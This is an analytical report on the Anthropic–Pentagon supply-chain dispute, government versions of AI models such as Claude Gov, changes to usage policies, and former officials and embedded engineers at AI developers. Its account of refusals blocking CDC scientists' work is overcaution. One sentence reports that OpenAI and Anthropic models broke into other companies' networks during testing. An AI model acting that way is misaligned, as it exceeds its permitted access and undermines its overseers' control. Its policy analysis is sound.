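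Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. In their view, a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without any bad motive. It is enough that the supplier might shape the product so that it denies users some function. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The judges applied this reading to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had already blocked some tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic pointed out that it had no "remote 'kill switch'", but this did not persuade the judges. They reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour again whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

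Anthropic faces a difficulty here. A model that never changes is safe from interference by its supplier, but it soon goes out of date, and Hegseth's January strategy calls for rapid replacement. The Pentagon could still test each version and reject a bad one, as Lin had emphasised, but a department that has built its systems around Claude may find it hard to do without the next release.

The majority's definition is also very broad. Training a model to refuse a type of request counts as manipulating its design, and the refusal counts as denying a function to the user. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them could meet the definition. The law also requires the Pentagon to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the court did not make the second condition demanding.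 It allowed Hegseth to prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every possible use of Claude by every main contractor.

Judges Katsas and Rao thought advance notice would not have helped Anthropic, because the company had since made its case and lost. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. They disagree mainly about motive. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, whereas Katsas and Rao found that it acted because the company rejected an essential contract term. Lin was also reviewing the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online, so the two courts were not judging quite the same conduct.

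### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". Bot Mutiny quotes passages from her dissent in which she read the word alongside the verbs before it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that in such a list, "manipulate" means to act in an intentionally subversive and deceptive way, so the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

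A summary of the D.C. Circuit case on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, reverses her position by describing her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. She had also told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice and that Hegseth's decision was "a spectacular overreach by the government".

Henderson also worried about the next supplier. Whoever replaced Anthropic would know that it could either agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Selten's chain-store model describes this deterrent effect, and Henderson thought the majority had made it lawful.

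Each reading of the statute has some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law, which suggests that it wanted to cover more than hostile powers. But covering more people does not imply covering more kinds of conduct. If "manipulate" covers any design choice that stops a product from doing something, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions first. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

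### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's decision.

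The request may well succeed. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably hear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month, and the Clearinghouse's summary, updated on 16 November, mentions no settlement. The government separately appealed against an injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

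For now, the section 4713 designation remains in force, so Lin's ruling has not reopened the Pentagon's supply chain to Claude.

### Which limits moved

Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions during ordinary bargaining, before anyone threatened it, and kept the remaining two despite the ultimatum. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides might have found wording they could both accept, but they did not sign it. The prospect of a wider deployment seems to have done more to loosen the restrictions here than the threat of exclusion did.

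All these restrictions were terms of use. Neither ruling describes Anthropic retraining Claude to satisfy the Pentagon during the dispute, or the Pentagon asking it to. Claude Gov's looser safeguards predated the dispute. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can influence a developer's contract terms, but weak evidence that it can change a model.

The designations changed some products without changing any model. A company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. If the two models refuse different requests, the agency ends up with software that behaves differently. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts.

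### What rivals could infer

Lin thought that Hegseth and Trump wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that the intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. Those companies could draw several lessons, not all of which lead to weaker limits.

One possible lesson for developers is to settle disagreements in private. If Lin is right about the government's motive, Anthropic's public criticism hurt it more than its contract terms did. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with limits on the same subjects, which is consistent with this, although its limits were also weaker. A developer that learned this lesson might keep its safeguards but stop talking about them. In a similar warning to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" about the risks of their own technology.

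The September ruling gives developers a more direct reason to change their models. A restriction trained into a model can now count as part of a supply chain risk, even if the developer disclosed it and meant well. Moving the restriction into the contract would not help, since a contract term started this dispute. The safest model to sell to the Pentagon would be one that refuses almost nothing, under a contract that restricts almost nothing. The CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors more uncertain about what could get them excluded.

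A developer could respond less drastically by telling the Pentagon exactly what each new version refuses and helping it test for unexpected behaviour. That would address the operational worry that a system might fail without warning, while leaving the developer's limits in place. But it might not satisfy officials. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its two limits from the start, and the Pentagon was already testing its models.

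Rivals could also notice that officials who had banned Claude in February were discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April, apparently because they wanted its capabilities. A developer with a clearly better model might conclude that it can risk refusing, but the risk would be much greater for one whose model is easy to replace.

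## Government versions of models and rewritten usage policies

### Claude Gov

Anthropic was supplying the military with a different model from the one it sold to everyone else almost a year before the Pentagon moved to exclude the company. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic announced the product that June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company built the models on "direct feedback from our government customers", and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy calls them "custom-built for our national security customers".

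According to Anthropic, government agencies changed how one of its models behaves. The change made the model less restrictive, and it is the clearest documented case of government influence on model design at an American developer.

It is unclear how much less restrictive Claude Gov is, because Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate. Some of the change may only have removed mistaken refusals. It makes sense for a commercial model to treat a document marked "top secret" as a leak, but an analyst on a classified network works with such documents all day. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described a broader change, in which Claude Gov was "less prone to refuse" some requests that civilian customers may not make, such as those involving military operations and threat analysis. Each description suited its audience, as Anthropic was reassuring the public about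 safety in 2025 and trying to show a court in 2026 that it had been a cooperative supplier.

Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The shared testing is not evidence that the models behave alike, because different models can score differently on the same tests.

Anthropic may also have trained Claude Gov on different principles. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its "mainline, general-access" models, and acknowledged that some specialised models "don't fully fit" the document. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* treats this as a military exception. That is plausible, since Claude Gov is Anthropic's best-known specialised model, but the constitution's sentence about specialised models does not mention the armed forces.

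The table below compares the commercial terms in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with the Pentagon's arrangements in early 2026. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Most of the Pentagon details come from the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
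| Training | Follows the published constitution | Fine-tuned for classified work, with fewer refusals |
| Safeguards while the model runs | Detect harmful activity and can block or limit an answer | Record risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Anthropic's view of misuse | Its staff monitor for violations | It cannot see the prompts or the scores |
| Weapons | No weapons design or targeting software | Military operations allowed, but not lethal autonomous warfare |
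| Surveillance | No tracking of people without their consent | Foreign intelligence analysis and some collection allowed, but not mass surveillance of Americans |
| Hacking | Only with the system owner's permission | Offensive cyber operations allowed |
| Enforcement | Anthropic can warn, slow down or cut off a customer | Anthropic has only its contractual rights |

The model's training is the only protection Anthropic supplies with Claude Gov that can stop a request. Training the model to refuse less therefore matters more than it would in the commercial product, where a classifier can still block an answer if the model does not refuse. The Pentagon may run its own filters, but it has not described any.

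OpenAI used this weakness to defend its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026, writing that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was promoting a rival product and did not name the labs, but its description fits Claude Gov fairly well. In Anthropic's defence, an intelligence agency is unlikely to let a contractor read its prompts, and a filter that wrongly blocks an urgent request on a closed network could do real harm.

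### The published exceptions

Anthropic first announced exceptions for government users in June 2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. All other restrictions remained, including those on weapons and malicious cyber operations.

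Anthropic's help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, had barely changed by December 2025, but by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could reply that a lawful military operation is not "malicious", but few readers of the page would have guessed that it permitted offensive hacking. The page also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be. The company had been releasing its strongest models at Level 3 since May 2025.

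In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Nossel, a free expression advocate who sits on Meta's oversight board, noticed a similar gap between the public exceptions and the practices described in Anthropic's complaint. She argued that Anthropic was presenting one Claude with firm ethical limits and another that would do almost anything the Pentagon asked, provided Claude could do it well. Her description of the second Claude goes too far, because Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business to keep two limits. But she was right that the public could not learn from the published policy what the military was allowed to do.

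A general clause in the current policy lets Anthropic tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the safeguards adequate. But law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the limits on surveillance, according to a Semafor report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

### The refusals at the health agency

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The court record does not describe the refused prompts, but they may well have concerned dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's commercial policy prohibits work on making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and safeguards meant to block such work could easily block an epidemiologist's ordinary questions about how a virus spreads or resists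 a drug.

Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic dealt with the problem promptly, but the fix took some time. In an email exchange with the Pentagon that began in December 2025, Anthropic called the issue "now almost resolved".

The record also contains no explanation of the fix. Anthropic could have relaxed a classifier for the CDC's account, added a system prompt describing the users as public health professionals, or moved the agency to another model. Retraining Claude to address one customer's complaint would have been slow and expensive, so a change that didn't involve retraining seems more likely.

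The incident is weak evidence of special treatment for a government customer. Anthropic's current policy lets users apply for adjusted safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a similar programme for cybersecurity, so a drug company with the CDC's problem could ask for similar help. The CDC's complaint might have prompted Anthropic to create the life sciences programme, which would be a case of spillover, but no public evidence connects the two.

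The government's lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. But when the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to stop using Claude in 2026, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, another part of the department, told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for the commercial model in serious scientific work, although ChatGPT and Gemini remained available.

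### What other developers supply

ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, differs from the commercial product mainly in where it runs. Agencies can host it in their own Microsoft cloud and manage their own security. According to OpenAI's announcement, it has many of the same features as ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and its users must follow the ordinary usage policies. OpenAI has also offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no platform fee and half off eligible usage. A large government customer can evidently get a much lower price for the same model.

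In June 2025 OpenAI began offering "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. It did not explain how they differ from its other models. The "mission models" in the disputed contract draft may or may not be the same thing.

OpenAI's terms for the Pentagon changed more visibly. When it announced its Pentagon pilot that month, it said all uses had to comply with its policies. The American Bazaar (2025) noted that those policies prohibited using its services to "develop or use weapons". By late February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had changed their terms to permit "any lawful purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. The Pentagon had asked for this change, which is strong evidence that it influenced how the models may be used.

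Google has not published a description of how Gemini behaves on the Pentagon's classified networks. 9to5Google quotes Google's reported promise to "assist in adjusting" safety settings, which suggests that government staff or contractors might make some of the changes themselves. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has asked for any adjustments. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the reported limit on autonomous weapons as "should not be used for", so the contract seems to use the weaker "should" instead of "shall".

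xAI announced Grok for Government in July 2025 and offered some customers custom models for national security and scientific work. Like OpenAI, it did not publish how these models differ from the commercial ones.

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, so Meta did not need to build a government version. In November 2024 it gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama, although its general terms prohibited military use. The same month, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a Llama model it had fine-tuned on military doctrine and the laws of war. In such cases a contractor decides what the government version refuses, and the change does not appear in Meta's own models.

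In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its services access to models from the French developer Mistral, hosted on French infrastructure. France's main concern seems to be control over where the models run. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could adapt those without asking the company to change its commercial product.

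OpenAI for Countries, a programme OpenAI launched in May 2025, offers foreign governments hosting and versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, adapted to the local language and culture. Adapting to a language can mean little more than training on more Estonian or Arabic text, but cultural adaptation could affect how the model answers questions about religion, sexuality or the ruling family. A government might have firm views on those answers, though the offer alone does not show that OpenAI has agreed to restrict them.

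### Policy changes and the nearest deals

Developers publish few details about the government versions of their models, so outsiders often look at changes to usage policies and public pledges instead. These changes are easier to date, and several happened around the time of a government deal.

| Date | Change | Nearest government deals | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Cybersecurity work with a Pentagon research agency from August 2023; Pentagon award in June 2025 | Simpler rules, and some national security work fits its mission |
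| June 2024 | Anthropic allows selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence | Two Claude models enter the US intelligence agencies' marketplace | Agencies have particular missions and legal powers |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies and contractors | Defence contractors begin building on Llama | Support for US security and American open models |
| February 2025 | Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Pentagon cloud contract from December 2022; Pentagon award in July 2025 | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
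| August 2025 | Anthropic adds detailed bans on malicious hacking | Pentagon award in July 2025 | More capable models create new risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its unilateral commitments to pause | Hegseth's ultimatum in the same week | Competitors were "blazing ahead" |

No single explanation is likely to fit every case in the table, which includes two commercial policies that became looser, one that became stricter, two exceptions for government users or their contractors, and a safety commitment unrelated to customers.

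The connection to government work is clearest for Anthropic's 2024 exceptions to its usage policy. The company announced them together with the marketplace launch and said it was adapting its agreements to the needs of government users. But the exceptions applied only to agencies that Anthropic selected.

OpenAI's change in January 2024 was broader because it applied to every customer. Until then, according to The Intercept, OpenAI had explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. It kept its ban on developing weapons. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software, and the old ban might have ruled out such work, so government ties probably contributed to the change. The $200 million award is a much less likely cause because it came 17 months later, unless OpenAI was already hoping for something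 like it.

### Why the dates do not settle the cause

Frontier developers now sign so many government deals that almost any policy change will happen close to one. If a developer announced a deal every four months, a policy change on a random date would be at most two months from the nearest deal, and one month away on average. A deal six weeks from a policy change would therefore be almost no evidence that the two were connected.

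How far Pentagon work seems to explain Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge depends on which deal is considered. Google may have dropped the pledge in the hope of winning work like its later Pentagon award. But it had shared a large Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022, and it kept the pledge for more than two years after signing. That delay is hard to explain if Pentagon money alone was enough to end the pledge.

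Meta opened Llama to the American military a few days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model. The decision may have been a response to that embarrassing story, an attempt to win defence business, or both. Meta's stated reason, supporting American security, is consistent with either motive.

Some policies have also become stricter, so a list of only loosened ones would mislead. *Usage policy update* (2025), published a month after Anthropic's Pentagon award, added a section prohibiting malware, network attacks and similar abuse. These limits applied to the public, and Anthropic ended up permitting hacking for the Pentagon. The update cited the growing ability of models to act on their own and the misuse Anthropic had described in a report that March. Its timing doesn't prove that the Pentagon influenced the new section. More likely,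 Anthropic added it because its models had become better at hacking.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that the company replaced its hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals in the same week that Hegseth threatened to exclude it. According to Nossel, Anthropic said that the earlier guarantees "did not make sense" when competitors were moving so fast.

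Despite the timing, the Pentagon probably did not cause this change. It wanted Anthropic to drop two usage limits, which the company kept, and Lin's detailed account of the negotiations does not mention the pause commitments. The policy is also long, so Anthropic had probably started rewriting it before the ultimatum. The government may have contributed indirectly, since a company that expects no binding rules for its rivals has less reason to bind itself.

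Internal drafts or emails that discussed a contract would be much better evidence than dates. Wording that matched an official's request would be too, and "any lawful purpose" does match one. It would also help to know whether developers with no government business made the same changes at the same time.

### Looking for spillover

Government terms do not seem to have loosened Anthropic's public policy. Under the November 2026 version, commercial customers still may not use Claude for arming drones, developing targeting software, battlefield management or predictive policing. The policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so an arms manufacturer could use Claude, but only for things like payroll and contracts.

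OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use in January 2024 applied to all users, because the ban had been part of its general policy. The change allowed customers to do more, but by itself it would not have made ChatGPT more willing to help them. To find out whether the model's behaviour also changed, someone would have had to ask it the same military questions before and after the removal and rule out the effects of ordinary updates.

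In June 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its model downgrades or rejects some requests partly for national security reasons. This is the most direct sign that national security has affected a commercial model. A spokesperson said the safeguards were meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips, which would erode an American advantage. The restrictions apply to a product that businesses and ordinary users buy, although Anthropic said they did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work.

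There is no public evidence that an official requested these safeguards. Anthropic had long supported limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it may simply have built its own views into the product. This would fit the theory that developers and governments can share beliefs without either pressuring the other. The company also has commercial reasons to hinder foreign competitors.

A government order can also affect everyone when a developer cannot separate the customers it covers from the rest. The June directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone applied only to foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality. Sources told Axios, for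 *They screwed us* (2026), that the government had acted hastily and with too little precision. The order changed who could use the models but not how they answered. But if a government demanded that a model refuse certain requests from foreign users, a developer that could not identify those users would have to train the model to refuse the same requests from everyone.

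## Advisers, officials, embedded engineers and staff who object

A customer can influence a product outside its contract if its former officials sit on the developer's board or the developer's engineers work alongside its staff. AI developers and the US government have formed many such connections since 2024. No public record links a named adviser, director or reserve officer to a particular decision about how a model behaves, but the records do show who had the power or opportunity to influence such decisions, and some of the financial interests involved.

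### OpenAI's safety committee

The strongest formal powers belong to members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's board formed it in May 2024, after several senior people left because they thought the company was neglecting safety, according to Responsible Statecraft. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In June, OpenAI (2024) appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to both the board and the committee, citing his experience in cybersecurity.

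The committee became much more powerful in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists several commitments OpenAI made in return for the state attorney general's agreement not to object. The committee can now require "mitigation measures" and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Nakasone was still a member in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy.

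The committee's powers are better suited to making a model safer than to making it more permissive. The committee can demand another safeguard or stop a release, but the Delaware commitments do not give it the power to order engineers to reduce refusals. A member who wanted a more permissive model could still argue against a safeguard that others proposed, or talk to executives informally.

Nakasone might also affect which risks OpenAI works on first. A former head of Cyber Command would probably take hacking and the theft of model weights very seriously. If OpenAI moved staff to those problems as a result, he would have influenced design even if nobody at the Pentagon had asked for it. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to worry about both before he arrived. Responsible Statecraft argued in 2024 that OpenAI should not use safety concerns to push the appointment through. Critics can point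 to OpenAI's later contract with Cyber Command as a commercial connection, but it isn't evidence that Nakasone changed a model.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, described him as still holding the government post and said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that post. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his government service in the past tense, so it is unclear how long the two positions overlapped.

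This recusal is broad. If Christiano cannot evaluate any model for the government, he cannot help OpenAI by going easy on its models or being hard on a competitor's. However, the recusal limits his work for the government, so he can still bring OpenAI a tester's general understanding of the risks, which could be good for safety.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If he changes OpenAI's models, he will probably make them more cautious. Such a change would be hard to attribute to the government, because he worked on these risks long before taking a government job.

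### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, former OpenAI chief research officer Bob McGrew, and the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects".

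The unit's connection to OpenAI has since weakened. Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* describes Weil and McGrew as former OpenAI executives. None of the three officers who joined in June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

The unit's conflict-of-interest rules were unclear at first. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the executives were commissioned "without clear recusal from future defense business". Army officials insisted that none of them would take part in contract decisions, but the article found almost no systematic oversight of the potential conflict.

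A year later the Army gave a much fuller answer in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Army spokesperson Orlandon Howard said the officers must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests. They file financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task the officers receive. The law also bars them from choosing vendors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Palantir's Shyam Sankar could not work on any AI programme as a reservist and had helped manage talent instead. The financial disclosures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well the system works.

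According to Miller, the first four officers helped the Army place software developers in operational units and find ways to make munitions faster. They also advised on adapting self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. This advice concerned what the Army should do with technology, not how a language model answers questions.

Recusal rules are meant to stop an executive from steering Army money to an employer, which is a different problem from influence on design. An officer can follow every rule and still return to a civilian job with a much better idea of what commanders want from AI. If Detachment 201 has affected a model, it most likely did so through this knowledge, which a financial disclosure form would not reveal.

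### Former officials at the developers

Anthropic created a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025, a month after its Pentagon award (Anthropic, 2025). The 11 founding members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan and former CIA deputy director David Cohen. Their job is to suggest valuable government uses of AI, strengthen the company's partnerships with public bodies and support standards for responsible national security work. The announcement mentions no power to vote on models or contracts. It also contains no recusal rules, although Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor.

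One member, Richard Fontaine, has more formal power through his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Two other members had run the National Nuclear Security Administration, but their appointments cannot have started Anthropic's work with that agency on nuclear safeguards, which was already under way.

Six months after announcing the council, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its defence business. The council's advice is not publicly known. Its members may have supported the two limits, or urged a compromise that Anthropic's leaders rejected. Either way, having a council full of former security officials did not make the company accept the Pentagon's terms.

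OpenAI's latest senior hire from the Pentagon has a role closer to product design. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, would advise on using AI for national security, especially with American allies. Part of the job is to help "internal OpenAI teams understand the operational needs" of security institutions around the world. If Driscoll told a team that analysts cannot get answers to ordinary military questions, the team would have a reason to retrain the model. The team might also learn from him that soldiers trust wrong answers too readily, and train the model to express more doubt.

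Driscoll had left the Pentagon only two months earlier. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who saw the appointment as part of a "trend" of hiring significant officials to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with the government. Lee also thought it could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. US law temporarily restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments but mostly leaves them free to advise a company's own staff. But *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Driscoll left after months of tension with Hegseth. He is therefore unlikely to pass on what Hegseth wants from a model.

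Former officials do not always take the government's side. In March 2026, Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The brief is on the D.C. Circuit's docket. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he joined OpenAI in June to work on its policy for frontier AI and its internal governance.

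Some former officials worked on AI safety in government. Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre's predecessor, and set up its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 AI Leaders in US Government & Military in 2025* (2025) lists her as head of Anthropic's "beneficial deployments" team.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work for OpenAI's government business, is the clearest case of a former official playing a public part in a Pentagon deal. She had been chief of staff to a former Secretary of the Army, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. She spoke at the February 2026 staff meeting where OpenAI's leaders discussed the Pentagon negotiations, Fortune (2026) reported, and later defended the surveillance terms in public. She helped to explain the contract, but this is not evidence that she changed how ChatGPT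 behaves.

### An official with a stake in xAI

Officials can have financial interests in developers too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared in March 2025 that he held a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million. He sold it on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million. Ethics records give only ranges, so his gain could have been anywhere from $4 million to $24.5 million. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports a gain of $24 million, which is close to the maximum. The Pentagon says Michael followed the rules.

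Michael still held the stake when xAI received its Pentagon award in July 2025, and when he began exchanging drafts with Anthropic, an xAI competitor, that December. No public evidence shows that the stake affected the award or the negotiations. Michael had sold it well before Hegseth's ultimatum, and the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" terms from the other developers too. But if he did follow the rules, they allowed an official to negotiate with one developer while owning part of another, and even a scrupulous official in that position would find it hard to convince Anthropic that the stake made no difference.

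Michael remained influential in the fall. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force. He told the outlet that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

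### Briefings, forecasts and embedded engineers

The July 2025 contracts made exchanging advice a routine part of the work. According to documents The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats were meant "to inform development / release of technologies". This is the most direct contractual evidence that officials hoped to influence what the companies built and when they released it, but the clause does not require companies to change either.

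Besides advising the Pentagon on strategy, the developers agreed to report on how well their models performed and predict how the technology would develop. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI and run seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

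Under its amended contract of 27 February 2026, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. The company can send them to combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and to units below them.

Suppose an analyst at one of these commands finds that the model refuses to translate threats in an intercepted message. An embedded engineer might rewrite the system prompt that afternoon, which would affect only the command's own system. The engineer might also describe the problem to colleagues who are training the next model, and they might fix it for everyone. Neither step would need a new contract. Or the engineer could find that the model invents details in its translations and ask for stronger safeguards. The contract permits this kind of close work, but the released documents do not show whether it has changed a model.

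The developers' promise to forecast the risks of their own future models is more controversial. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called it a conflict of interest, and said that letting companies judge risks with life-or-death consequences was a "subversion of democratic processes". She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such developers were fit to help build guardrails. She wants the government to rely on independent assessments instead.

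The contracts justify using the developers' expertise by describing the companies as having "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI, which could help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". This argument is reasonable because a developer can test a model months before anyone outside has access to it, and may be the only one who knows that the next version is much better at hacking. Khlaaf's own example also shows that developers sometimes report embarrassing failures.

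But knowing what a model can do is different from deciding whether its risks are acceptable. A developer might sincerely warn about foreign AI and recommend its own product as the answer, while paying less attention to that product's errors in choosing targets. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by asking developers for their test results and having independent experts judge the risks. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if officials simply adopt the companies' forecasts. The contracts do not show how officials use those forecasts.

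### Staff protests in 2026

Employees have mostly pushed in the opposite direction. In late April 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. About a third of all signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

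The signatories argued that Google could not monitor its models on a closed network, so rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with harmful uses. Google confirmed the Pentagon deal the next day. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, but the company did not back down.

In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The number was smaller in 2026, perhaps partly because staff knew little about the deal. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of it because Google never clearly told them. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She also thought layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining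 position.

Google's options had also changed. Maven was a single project with an end date, whereas by 2026 Google was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified systems. Competitors had accepted the "any lawful use" clause, and Anthropic's exclusion had shown the risk of refusing it. Even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough to change Google's decision.

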